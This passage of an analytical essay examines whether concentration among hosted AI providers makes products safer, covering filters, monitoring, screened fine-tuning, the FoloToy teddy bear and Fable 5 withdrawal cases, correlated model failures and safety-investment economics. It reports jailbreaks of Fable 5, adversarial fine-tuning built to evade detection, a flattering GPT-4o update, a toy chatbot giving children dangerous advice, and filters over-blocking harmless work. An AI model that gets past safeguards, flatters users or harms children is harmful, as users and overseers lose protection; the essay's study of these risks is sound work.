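Filters block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic, which makes the hosted model Fable 5, deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. With the margin in place, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter should reach only harmless or borderline material. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model, which meant blocking more legitimate work.

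Monitoring can catch patterns that a check on a single request would miss. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly score high, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the customer's access to the model. Where the customer supplies safety identifiers, OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole company. For now, it may do this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It relies on the customer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

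The other two companies also look beyond single requests. Microsoft's systems and staff analyse requests and answers for signs of abuse, according to its *Data privacy*. Under the 2025 version of its *Abuse monitoring*, a customer who fails to deal with the problem can lose access. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admits that this rule has lost it goodwill.

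### What a product's maker can loosen

The maker of the chemistry tutor writes its own instructions to the model and can add its own filters. It may also have some control over the provider's filters. On Foundry, a customer can create a filter and attach it to one product but not another, and Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes all of the default protections as configurable. However, customers have to apply for what Microsoft calls modified guardrails or modified abuse monitoring. According to Microsoft's *Limited access*, only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply.

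OpenAI and Anthropic also make exceptions for selected customers. OpenAI's special access programme offers a less restricted service for beneficial work in the life sciences. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was at first available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

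Products on the same hosted model don't all have the same protection, but they start with the provider's defaults, and customers have to ask for the larger exemptions. By contrast, a firm that downloads an open-weight model starts with no filter.

A cloud host can also extend its defaults to open-weight models. Microsoft lists models from nine makers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, in its instructions for attaching a filter. This benefit comes from concentration among hosts and would remain even if the models came from dozens of makers.

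### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without handing over the weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the new model stays on the provider's servers. This lets the provider screen the examples, test the finished model and filter its output.

OpenAI rejects training files that its automatic check flags as unsafe. The check may also reject harmless files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the company had blocked clean data without explaining what triggered the block. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company also tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If the model fails too many tests in any one category, OpenAI blocks it from use.

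Microsoft takes the same two steps, and its usual filters still apply once the fine-tuned model is in use. Permission to loosen one control doesn't necessarily extend to another. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft had rejected her organisation's training data as violent, even though the organisation needed those examples to build a classifier and already had approval to modify its content filters.

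Testing the finished model matters because harmless training data can weaken refusals too, as Qi and colleagues found on OpenAI's service in 2023. A screen for harmful examples would not flag such data. Deliberate misuse is harder to catch. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, warn that an attack may escape detection if its training data is harmful only by implication. They built an AI agent that examines the data together with the model before and after fine-tuning, then gives the job a risk score. Their tests with eight strong attacks showed that such an agent can detect harmful fine-tuning before anyone uses the model. A provider that runs the training has the data and both versions of the model, so it can run this audit, whereas a site that hosts finished models may never see the training data.

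OpenAI is now closing the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the dates:

- On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On July 2, it stopped new training for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, it will stop new training for the remaining customers.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. For example, OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down on October 23, 2026. A provider can retire all the hosted models derived from a base model on a date it chooses, which nobody can do with the thousands of repackaged copies on Hugging Face.

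Customers still have other places to fine-tune. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee who writes as davevoutila (2026) said in February that current Foundry customers, who number in the hundreds, could keep training those two OpenAI models.

After the closure, products that stay on OpenAI's models will probably keep the refusals OpenAI gave them more often, because fewer customers will change the weights. But a firm that needs fine-tuning may turn to an open-weight model, where nobody has to screen the data or test the result. Which effect is larger depends on how many firms leave, which OpenAI's schedule doesn't show.

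### The teddy bear that lost its supplier

Evidence on how these controls work in practice comes mainly from individual cases. Cases can show that a provider has a control and is willing to use it, but not how often the control works, because the public rarely hears about unannounced suspensions or misuse that the provider missed.

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested four toys with built-in chatbots for its report *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). One was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It discussed sexual fetishes with the testers and explained how to light matches. OpenAI confirmed in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that it had then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy's chief executive said in CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled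 teddy bear suspended* (2025) that the company had withdrawn all its AI toys and begun a safety audit.

OpenAI could act against every Kumma bear in use by closing one account, but it acted only after the consumer group published its findings. OpenAI did not say in its public statements that its own monitoring had already flagged the bear.

FoloToy put the toys back on sale within weeks, apparently with a new chatbot supplier. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, the company said on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

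FoloToy may also have kept using OpenAI's models. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the models owners could choose on FoloToy's web portal. The headline overstates the evidence, because neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. In 2026, Landymore reported in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI had since told PIRG the suspension was still in force, but that FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Without more information from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether the suspension held.

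In December 2025 PIRG found that FoloToy's bear, Kumma, no longer gave the advice on matches or sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The reason is unclear, since FoloToy had changed models, announced new safeguards of its own and received a lot of bad publicity. Changing models would not have been enough by itself, because in PIRG's original tests Kumma had also told testers where to find knives, pills and matches when it ran on a model from Mistral. In February 2026 two American senators were still asking FoloToy why its earlier safeguards had failed and how it had updated them (letter from Senator Blackburn's office, 2026).

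PIRG also tested how easily a toymaker could get access to AI models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for children. The testers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys whose sellers claimed to use them.

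OpenAI allows some toymakers to use its models and has said that those companies are responsible for keeping children safe. It also runs its own classifiers to help protect minors. But a general filter can't easily apply standards meant for children if the provider doesn't know that the user is a child. For example, information about where to find matches is harmless in a camping guide but dangerous when a talking toy gives it to a child. When a harm depends on who the user is, the product's maker has to supply much of the protection, even if only a few companies provide the models.

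### A faulty update and its repair

A provider's mistakes can reach users as quickly as its repairs. In the GPT-4o case that Casper and colleagues describe, users could not refuse the April 2025 update that made the model flattering, and they got the previous version back without having to do anything.

It is less clear how far the update reached into other companies' products. OpenAI sells developers dated versions of its models, so a product can stay on one version after newer ones come out. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for October 2026. A product that stayed on that version would have avoided the April 2025 fault, but also missed any later improvement in the model's refusals.

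Product makers have good reason to choose a fixed version. Cen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that base models often change in unexpected or undocumented ways, which can make products built on them malfunction. Built-in controls therefore spread more slowly than the provider's reach would suggest. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it may give less for safety reasons. Providers can update filters and monitoring more easily because they don't have to change the model.

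### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used Anthropic's control over its own servers to cut off access to two models worldwide. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent it a letter, which a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls this extension of export controls unprecedented.

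Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 pm, and it took effect immediately. The company disabled both models for everyone, a broader restriction than the government had asked for, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

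The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complied but objected that this was a narrow jailbreak with no harmful result, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

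On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of American users. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there separately.

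Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained while the model was offline. The company reports that the filter blocks the method from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Every product built on Fable 5 got both the stronger blocking and the extra false alarms, whether or not its users had ever tried the jailbreak.

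The case is strong evidence that governments can control a hosted model through its provider. One letter stopped access within hours, which would not have been possible with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The case also shows the risk of depending on one provider. Anthropic said Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people, and companies that had built products on it lost the model without warning because of a dispute they had no part in. Many of them may have had no replacement ready, since most of the applications in Borri and colleagues' data relied on one model.

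The episode is much weaker evidence that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, anyone who wanted that kind of help could have got it elsewhere throughout the 19 days.

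### Where a refused customer can go

The toy case and Anthropic's tests both indicate that a provider can close its own service to a customer or to everyone, but can't close its competitors' services. FoloToy apparently needed only days to find another supplier, and the customers who choose models on its portal can switch even more easily.

A concentrated market leaves a refused customer with fewer places to try. If three hosted providers had nearly all the capable models and all three turned away the same customers, those customers would have few capable models left to use. But the providers would need similar rules and some way to recognise a customer that another provider had banned. PIRG's sign-up test suggests that most providers don't ask for enough information to recognise even their own banned customers under a new name.

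Providers have begun to cooperate on jailbreaks, though not on banned customers. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Four companies can agree on such a scale more easily than forty could. It should help a provider decide how urgently to repair its own filters, but it wouldn't prevent a customer banned by one provider from signing up with another.

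Open-weight models are the last resort for a customer that every host has refused. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found developers building on models without safeguards, but the search doesn't show how many had first lost access to a hosted model. Many probably never applied for access. FoloToy is therefore the clearest example of a customer that changed suppliers after a ban. It moved to another hosted service, where ByteDance could in principle apply its own filters.

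## Whether products built on shared models fail together

Suppose that 1,000 products each have a safety control with a 1% chance of failing. If every product has its own control and the controls fail independently, the control will usually fail in about 10 products. If all 1,000 products share a single control from one provider, there is a 99% chance that it fails in none of them and a 1% chance that it fails in all of them. The average number of failures is 10 in both cases.

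| | 1,000 independent controls | One shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one product fails | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail at once | practically zero | 1% |
| Average of the squared number of failures | 110 | 10,000 |

The last row matters if harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, so that ten failures at once do 100 times as much harm as one. For independent controls, the average of the squared number of failures is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 9.9 + 10² ≈ 110. For the shared control, it is 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000. The shared control would have to fail about 90 times less often to do no more harm on average than the independent ones.

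Harm grows this way when failures make each other worse. If one company's AI assistant starts paying fraudulent invoices, its bank can probably sort out the problem. If 1,000 companies' assistants do so on the same morning, the banks may not cope, and switching to a rival product with the same fault won't help the companies. The square is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast such harm grows.

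For other harms, the total is the sum of the harm to each user. If a tutoring product gives a student dangerous advice about mixing chemicals, the student is no worse off even if 999 other products would have given the same advice. For harms like this, the two markets do equal harm on average.

Some harms, such as help with a weapon, require only one control to fail. If each control has a 1% chance of failing, at least one of 1,000 independent controls will almost certainly fail, whereas a single shared control has a 1% chance of failing. The shared control is much safer against these harms, unless people can use an uncensored open-weight model instead.

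### Monoculture in theory

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that has no variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a ranking from an outside vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either firm's own, but both firms get the same list. If both use it, the firm that hires second gets the vendor's second choice. A separate ranking, even a somewhat less accurate one, would add new information about the remaining candidates.

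Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always a level of vendor accuracy at which both firms rationally choose the shared list and both would have done better without it. Let A stand for using the shared list and H for using one's own ranking. U_H is the expected quality of the first hire when that firm uses its own ranking. U_AH is the expected quality of the second hire when the first firm used the shared list and the second firm uses its own. U_HH is the same when both use their own. As the vendor's accuracy rises, it reaches a point at which a firm whose rival uses the list is indifferent about joining in. At that point, the total quality of the two hires is

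W_AA = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH = W_HH

The inequality holds because a rival with a less accurate ranking more often leaves the best candidate available. If the vendor is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer the list but are still worse off together.

Later theory suggests the loss is limited. For hiring markets with shared advice, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

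The theorem doesn't apply directly to safety controls, because it depends on the firms competing for the same person. Two products can both refuse the same harmful request without interfering with each other. The older worry about a shock is more relevant, because a new jailbreak or a faulty update, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, can affect every product that shares the weakness.

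### Whether sharing a model makes failures coincide

An early test of whether products built on the same model fail in the same cases gave mixed results. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often every system in a group fails the same individual, then divided this by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 10% of people, both would fail 1% of people by chance alone. If both actually fail 3%, the ratio is 3.

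They first tested shared training data, using loan records and census answers. Systems trained on the same records generally, though not always, shared more failures than systems trained on separate samples from the same source. Each system's error rate was nearly the same either way, so testing each system alone would not have revealed the difference.

Next they tested shared models. For images, they built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, an existing image model, and others used the same design but were trained from scratch. To their surprise, the systems trained from scratch shared the most failures. They suspect these systems picked up quirks of the small celebrity dataset, whereas CLIP had already learned from a much larger dataset.

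How developers adapted the shared model also mattered. Failures coincided more when developers left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they fine-tuned the whole model. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model used to classify text. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged led to about as much overlap in failures as full fine-tuning, so the fraction of weights that products have in common is a poor guide to how many failures they will share.

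These were small classifiers, not chatbots with refusal training. If the pattern holds for safety controls, products that only add a prompt to a hosted model would share the most failures, and fine-tuned ones would share fewer. But fine-tuning also tends to weaken refusals.

### Correlated errors in language models

Models from different makers also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

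| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Coming from the same company mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard than on HELM. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more often. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, while a shared company added 6.6 and a shared underlying design added 7.6.

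On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Distillation or an undisclosed licensing deal could produce such a match.

They also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market where each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because good judges should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. Still, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances, even though the firms drew on many models.

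Refusal by every product is the aim when a request is harmful, but it is a problem for a legitimate user, such as a security researcher, whose work every product mistakes for an attack. Many models also seem to share the opposite error of letting harmful requests through. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), 41.7% of test prompts got past all three models tested. The average failure rate was 64.8%, so if the models had failed independently, at most about 27% of prompts (0.648³) would have got past all three.

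### Hard questions or common origins

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such comparisons can exaggerate how much models have in common. Two models may both fail a question because it is hard, even if they share no data or design.

A reanalysis of the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards used a standard method from exam scoring, which gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and then measured the correlation that these did not explain. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared and some of it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, it shrank, but clusters of similar models remained. These clusters matched the models' makers and families better than they matched subjects such as maths, so common origins probably explain part of the correlation there.

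The HELM result is harder to interpret. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, their errors appeared almost uncorrelated, because the method treated every question that all the models got wrong as a hard one. The correlation reappeared when other companies' models were added for comparison. If all the models on HELM have similar training, the method could hide their similarity in the same way.

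Products may fail together because they share a model or because a request is hard to judge. The cause makes no difference to someone harmed by 1,000 simultaneous failures, but it matters a great deal for the argument about concentration. If hard requests are the main cause, a market with more providers would have most of the same failures.

### Counting the attacks that break a group of models

Exam questions measure accidental errors, whereas an attacker looks for weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, introduced a measure of how far a group of models shares weaknesses of this kind. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together get past a chosen share of the group, divided by the size of the group:

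systemic robustness = *k* / *M*

Here *M* is the number of models and *k* is the smallest sufficient number of attacks. If the target is all eight models in a group, the score is 1/8 when one attack works on every model and 1 when each model needs its own attack. Two groups with equally strong members can therefore have very different scores. Finding the true minimum is usually impractical, so the researchers search for an attack that works on as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat. This method can overestimate *k* but not underestimate it.

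The first test of the measure used groups of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups with more varied designs and training took more distinct attacks to break. When a varied group was then trained on one teacher model's labels for 240,000 images, breaking 85% of the group took substantially fewer attacks, although the individual programs were about as hard to break as before.

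They then tested two groups of language models on 100 harmful requests, before and after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the group.

| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
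| Eight models from five makers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

(The paper is inconsistent about the Claude version. Its main results use Opus 4.6, while a separate comparison in the appendix uses published models whose makers say they trained on answers from Opus 4.5.)

This is consistent with students inheriting a common teacher's weaknesses, but it doesn't establish that they do. No comparison group learned from several different teachers, so the drop could come from further training of any kind. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and the measure counts a model as broken if it complies with the plain request, even without an attack. The six original models also appear to be raw base models, which had no safety training to lose.

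A third test, on ten small models, helps separate the two explanations. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the group's systemic robustness fell by 15.0%, but the average robustness of individual models fell by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take this as evidence that shared weaknesses grew faster than individual ones. An experiment with several teacher models would be more convincing.

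### Why more providers may not mean more independence

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study of AI trading agents, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found little sign that buying models from different companies reduces shared failures. It should help if common origins are the main cause of those failures. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then checked whether the remaining behaviour was correlated between each pair of models.

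The correlation was stronger in more capable pairs of models. A pair's average capability significantly predicted it on two different scales, but sharing a provider did not. According to the paper, two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

Adding more agents can't remove this shared part of their behaviour. If each agent's unexplained behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average of *N* agents is

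(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. Eight agents would therefore bring the variance down to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if they were independent.

The finding on capability agrees with the HELM results, but the finding on companies is much weaker. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but only seven were tested, so just three of the 21 pairs came from the same company. That is too few to rule out a sizeable effect, and Hugging Face's much larger sample did show that sharing a company matters.

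Ross and colleagues also found that acting alike can be useful. In a simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent read the same false commentary, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market with only random traders. Each simulation used only one model, so this doesn't show that a mixture would have done better. A mixture might well have failed too, because the agents were all misled by the same commentary. A false web page could likewise mislead products from many providers at once.

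These results all come from a simplified market with one asset, and the behaviour the researchers isolated is not always a mistake. It is unknown whether safety controls follow the same pattern.

### Which defences of monoculture apply to safety controls

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. Raghavan also helped prove the 2021 theorem on the dangers of monoculture. They mainly discuss hiring, and some of their arguments apply to safety controls better than others.

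Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the worry about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The number of safety failures isn't fixed, since all 1,000 products can fail at once, or none. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this kind of exception with the example of film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would shut out more people. They expect award shows to differ anyway, because viewers would lose interest in identical results. Similar pressure on AI products to differ might not improve safety, because one way to differ is to refuse fewer requests.

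They argue more convincingly that a single algorithm is easier to inspect and correct than many interacting ones. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 reached every product built on that model at once. If harm also grows in proportion to how long a fault lasts, fixing a shared fault 90 times faster would offset the disadvantage in the opening example. This argument is much weaker for open-weight models, because the provider can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

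Another of their points is that separate algorithms don't make independent errors, and the measurements above support it. In the opening example, suppose that failures in the 1,000 separate controls have a correlation of 0.1 instead of zero. The average squared number of failures is then

9.9 × (1 + 999 × 0.1) + 10² ≈ 1,100

To break even, a shared control would now have to fail only about 9 times less often, instead of 90, so the case against concentration is quite sensitive to this correlation. Nobody has measured it for safety controls in real products, and agreement rates on exam questions can't simply be used instead because they are a different quantity.

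Critics also worry that a single algorithm gives people one target to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with many algorithms, a job applicant may only need to manipulate one. The same is true of attackers who need only one product to help them. But the reply doesn't address an attacker who wants to break many products at once, for example to steal data from every company that uses a popular assistant. That attacker benefits when a few attacks work on a whole group of models.

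Their argument about market forces applies less well to the choice of base model. If a shared hiring algorithm overlooks good candidates, a firm can profit by looking for better information. They cite theoretical work showing that when firms can choose freely, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the market reaches. But a company gains little from using an unusual base model so that its failures won't coincide with everyone else's, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

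Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into a single ensemble that everyone uses. In their simulations with 1,000 job candidates, an ensemble chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. A provider can do something similar by running several checks on each request. If two checks each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both fail only 0.01% of the time, which is 100 times less often than one check alone and just enough to break even with 1,000 independent controls.

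But if the two checks have a correlation of 0.1, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, which is only about 9 times less often than one check alone. Experience with software suggests that correlated failure is a real problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and others in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models often failed the same tests, and a majority vote among five of them achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Extra checks also cost money, and if any one of them can block a request, they will block more harmless requests too.

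Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it discourages exploration. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options, always picking the one that had done better so far. When everyone shared the same information, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. Separate groups were more likely to discover which was better, because at least one group usually kept trying it. Similarly, a dozen providers might try safety methods that three would overlook. A large provider could make up for this by testing different controls on different groups of customers, much as big websites already test their search results. But it would have to give some customers a control that it expects to be worse.

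## Who pays for safety when one provider serves many firms

One of the better economic arguments for concentration is that doing safety work once for many products saves money. But the provider has to find the work profitable, and its customers may respond by doing less themselves. Two economic models of how much each side would spend give different predictions about what happens when a government sets a minimum standard.

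### How firms respond to a provider's spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes one provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's doesn't. The analysis has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
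2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Everyone anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy solves the last one first and works backwards.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of training examples. A firm's own examples fit its product and count in full, but the provider's are more general, so *n* of them count only as n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A firm that adds *k* examples to the provider's *n* therefore has total safety of k + n^ρ. Accidents add b / (k + n^ρ)^β to the cost of each unit the firm sells, where *b* sets the size of that cost and β sets how quickly training reduces it.

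The firm stops adding examples when the next one would cost more than it saves. If each example costs λ, and *A* measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, it stops when total safety reaches

k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm fills whatever gap the provider leaves below that target:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose that k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5, so the provider's examples count as their square root.

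| Provider's examples | What they are worth to each firm | Examples each firm adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The provider's first 10,000 examples only replace work the firms would have done anyway, so the products end up no safer. A provider's large safety budget is therefore weak evidence that its customers' products are safer than they would otherwise have been.

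The replacement can still save money. If there are 100 firms, the provider's first 2,500 examples spare them about 5,000 between them.

Competition also affects the target, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Firms in Tsoy's model therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For ten firms selling fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas put each firm's target at twice that level. But competition also lowers profits, which gives each firm less reason to invest, so the target falls as more rivals enter.

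### Why more customers raise the provider's spending

In Tsoy's analysis, the provider loses nothing directly when a customer's chatbot misbehaves. It invests in safety because a safer model saves its customers money, and it can collect part of that saving through higher fees. The same safety training lets it charge every customer more, so its incentive to invest grows with the number of customers.

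While the provider is only replacing the firms' own work, and customers pay a fixed subscription, its most profitable number of examples is

n = (mφρλ / λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

Here *m* is the number of firms, φ is the provider's negotiated share of the gain, and λ_p is the provider's cost per example. If examples cost the provider and the firms the same and the two sides split the gain equally, this becomes (m/4)² in the running example. With 100 firms, the provider collects 625 examples, which are worth 25 to each firm, and each firm adds the other 75.

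The provider's 625 examples are fewer than would be best for the group. At that number, the provider and the 100 firms collect 8,125 examples in total (625 + 100 × 75). If the provider collected 2,500, they would need only 7,500 (2,500 + 100 × 50) for the same level of safety. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but each negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has already spent the money. The provider keeps only half of the gain, so it stops at 625.

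In this case underinvestment wastes money without making products less safe, because the firms make up the difference. That changes once the provider has enough customers to go beyond the firms' own target. Suppose new customers come from other industries, so they don't reduce one another's profits and k_m stays at 100. If β is 1, the provider passes the target at 400 customers and then collects (2,500m)^(2/3) examples. With 3,200 customers, eight times as many, it collects 40,000 examples, and total safety doubles to 200. If the provider received the whole gain instead of half, it would raise total safety to about 252.

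If all the new customers compete in one market of fixed size, the provider's incentive to invest soon levels off, because the total profit it can share barely grows. On these assumptions, a provider that serves many industries has more reason to invest than one that serves many rivals in the same industry.

The provider invests less in safety if it charges by the token, because the fee raises firms' costs on every sale and they produce less.

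### Several providers and open-weight models

In an appendix, Tsoy considers a market with several providers. A firm whose negotiations fail can then turn to another provider instead of giving up AI altogether, so it can insist on a lower fee. But the lower fee doesn't change how much an extra safety example is worth to the firm, so Tsoy concludes that the number of providers should make little difference to safety spending. This holds only if switching providers has some cost. Otherwise, providers would undercut each other until none made a profit, and they would leave the market.

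This conclusion probably understates the effect of concentration because it doesn't account for how providers divide the customers. If eight equal providers share the 3,200 customers, each has 400 and collects 10,000 examples. Total safety in every product is then 100 instead of 200, even though the eight providers together collect 80,000 examples, twice as many as the single provider did. By Tsoy's own formula, concentration makes products safer as long as the leading provider has enough customers that it provides more safety than they would provide for themselves. With fewer customers, concentration only lowers the cost of the same level of safety.

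A potential new competitor also pushes fees down. The existing provider can still profit because it spreads the cost of safety training over all its customers, while a single firm that brought in a new provider would have to cover that cost alone.

Tsoy assumes that a firm using an open-weight model starts with only a minimal level of safety and adds the rest itself. The firm would stop at its own target of 100. This assumption is too pessimistic for models such as gpt-oss, which come with refusal training. Still, a provider that charges no fees has no direct way to recover what it spends on other firms' safety.

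The result in favour of concentration covers only errors that become predictably rarer with more training. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Firms care about the errors the result covers because they lose money from them. If a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, the firm that sold it bears very little of the damage, so it has much less reason to pay for prevention.

Tsoy also adds up the harm from accidents, so a fault that hits 1,000 products at once counts as no more harmful than 1,000 separate faults. The formula assumes the provider's contribution stays intact, although ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

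### How a weak rule can make products less safe

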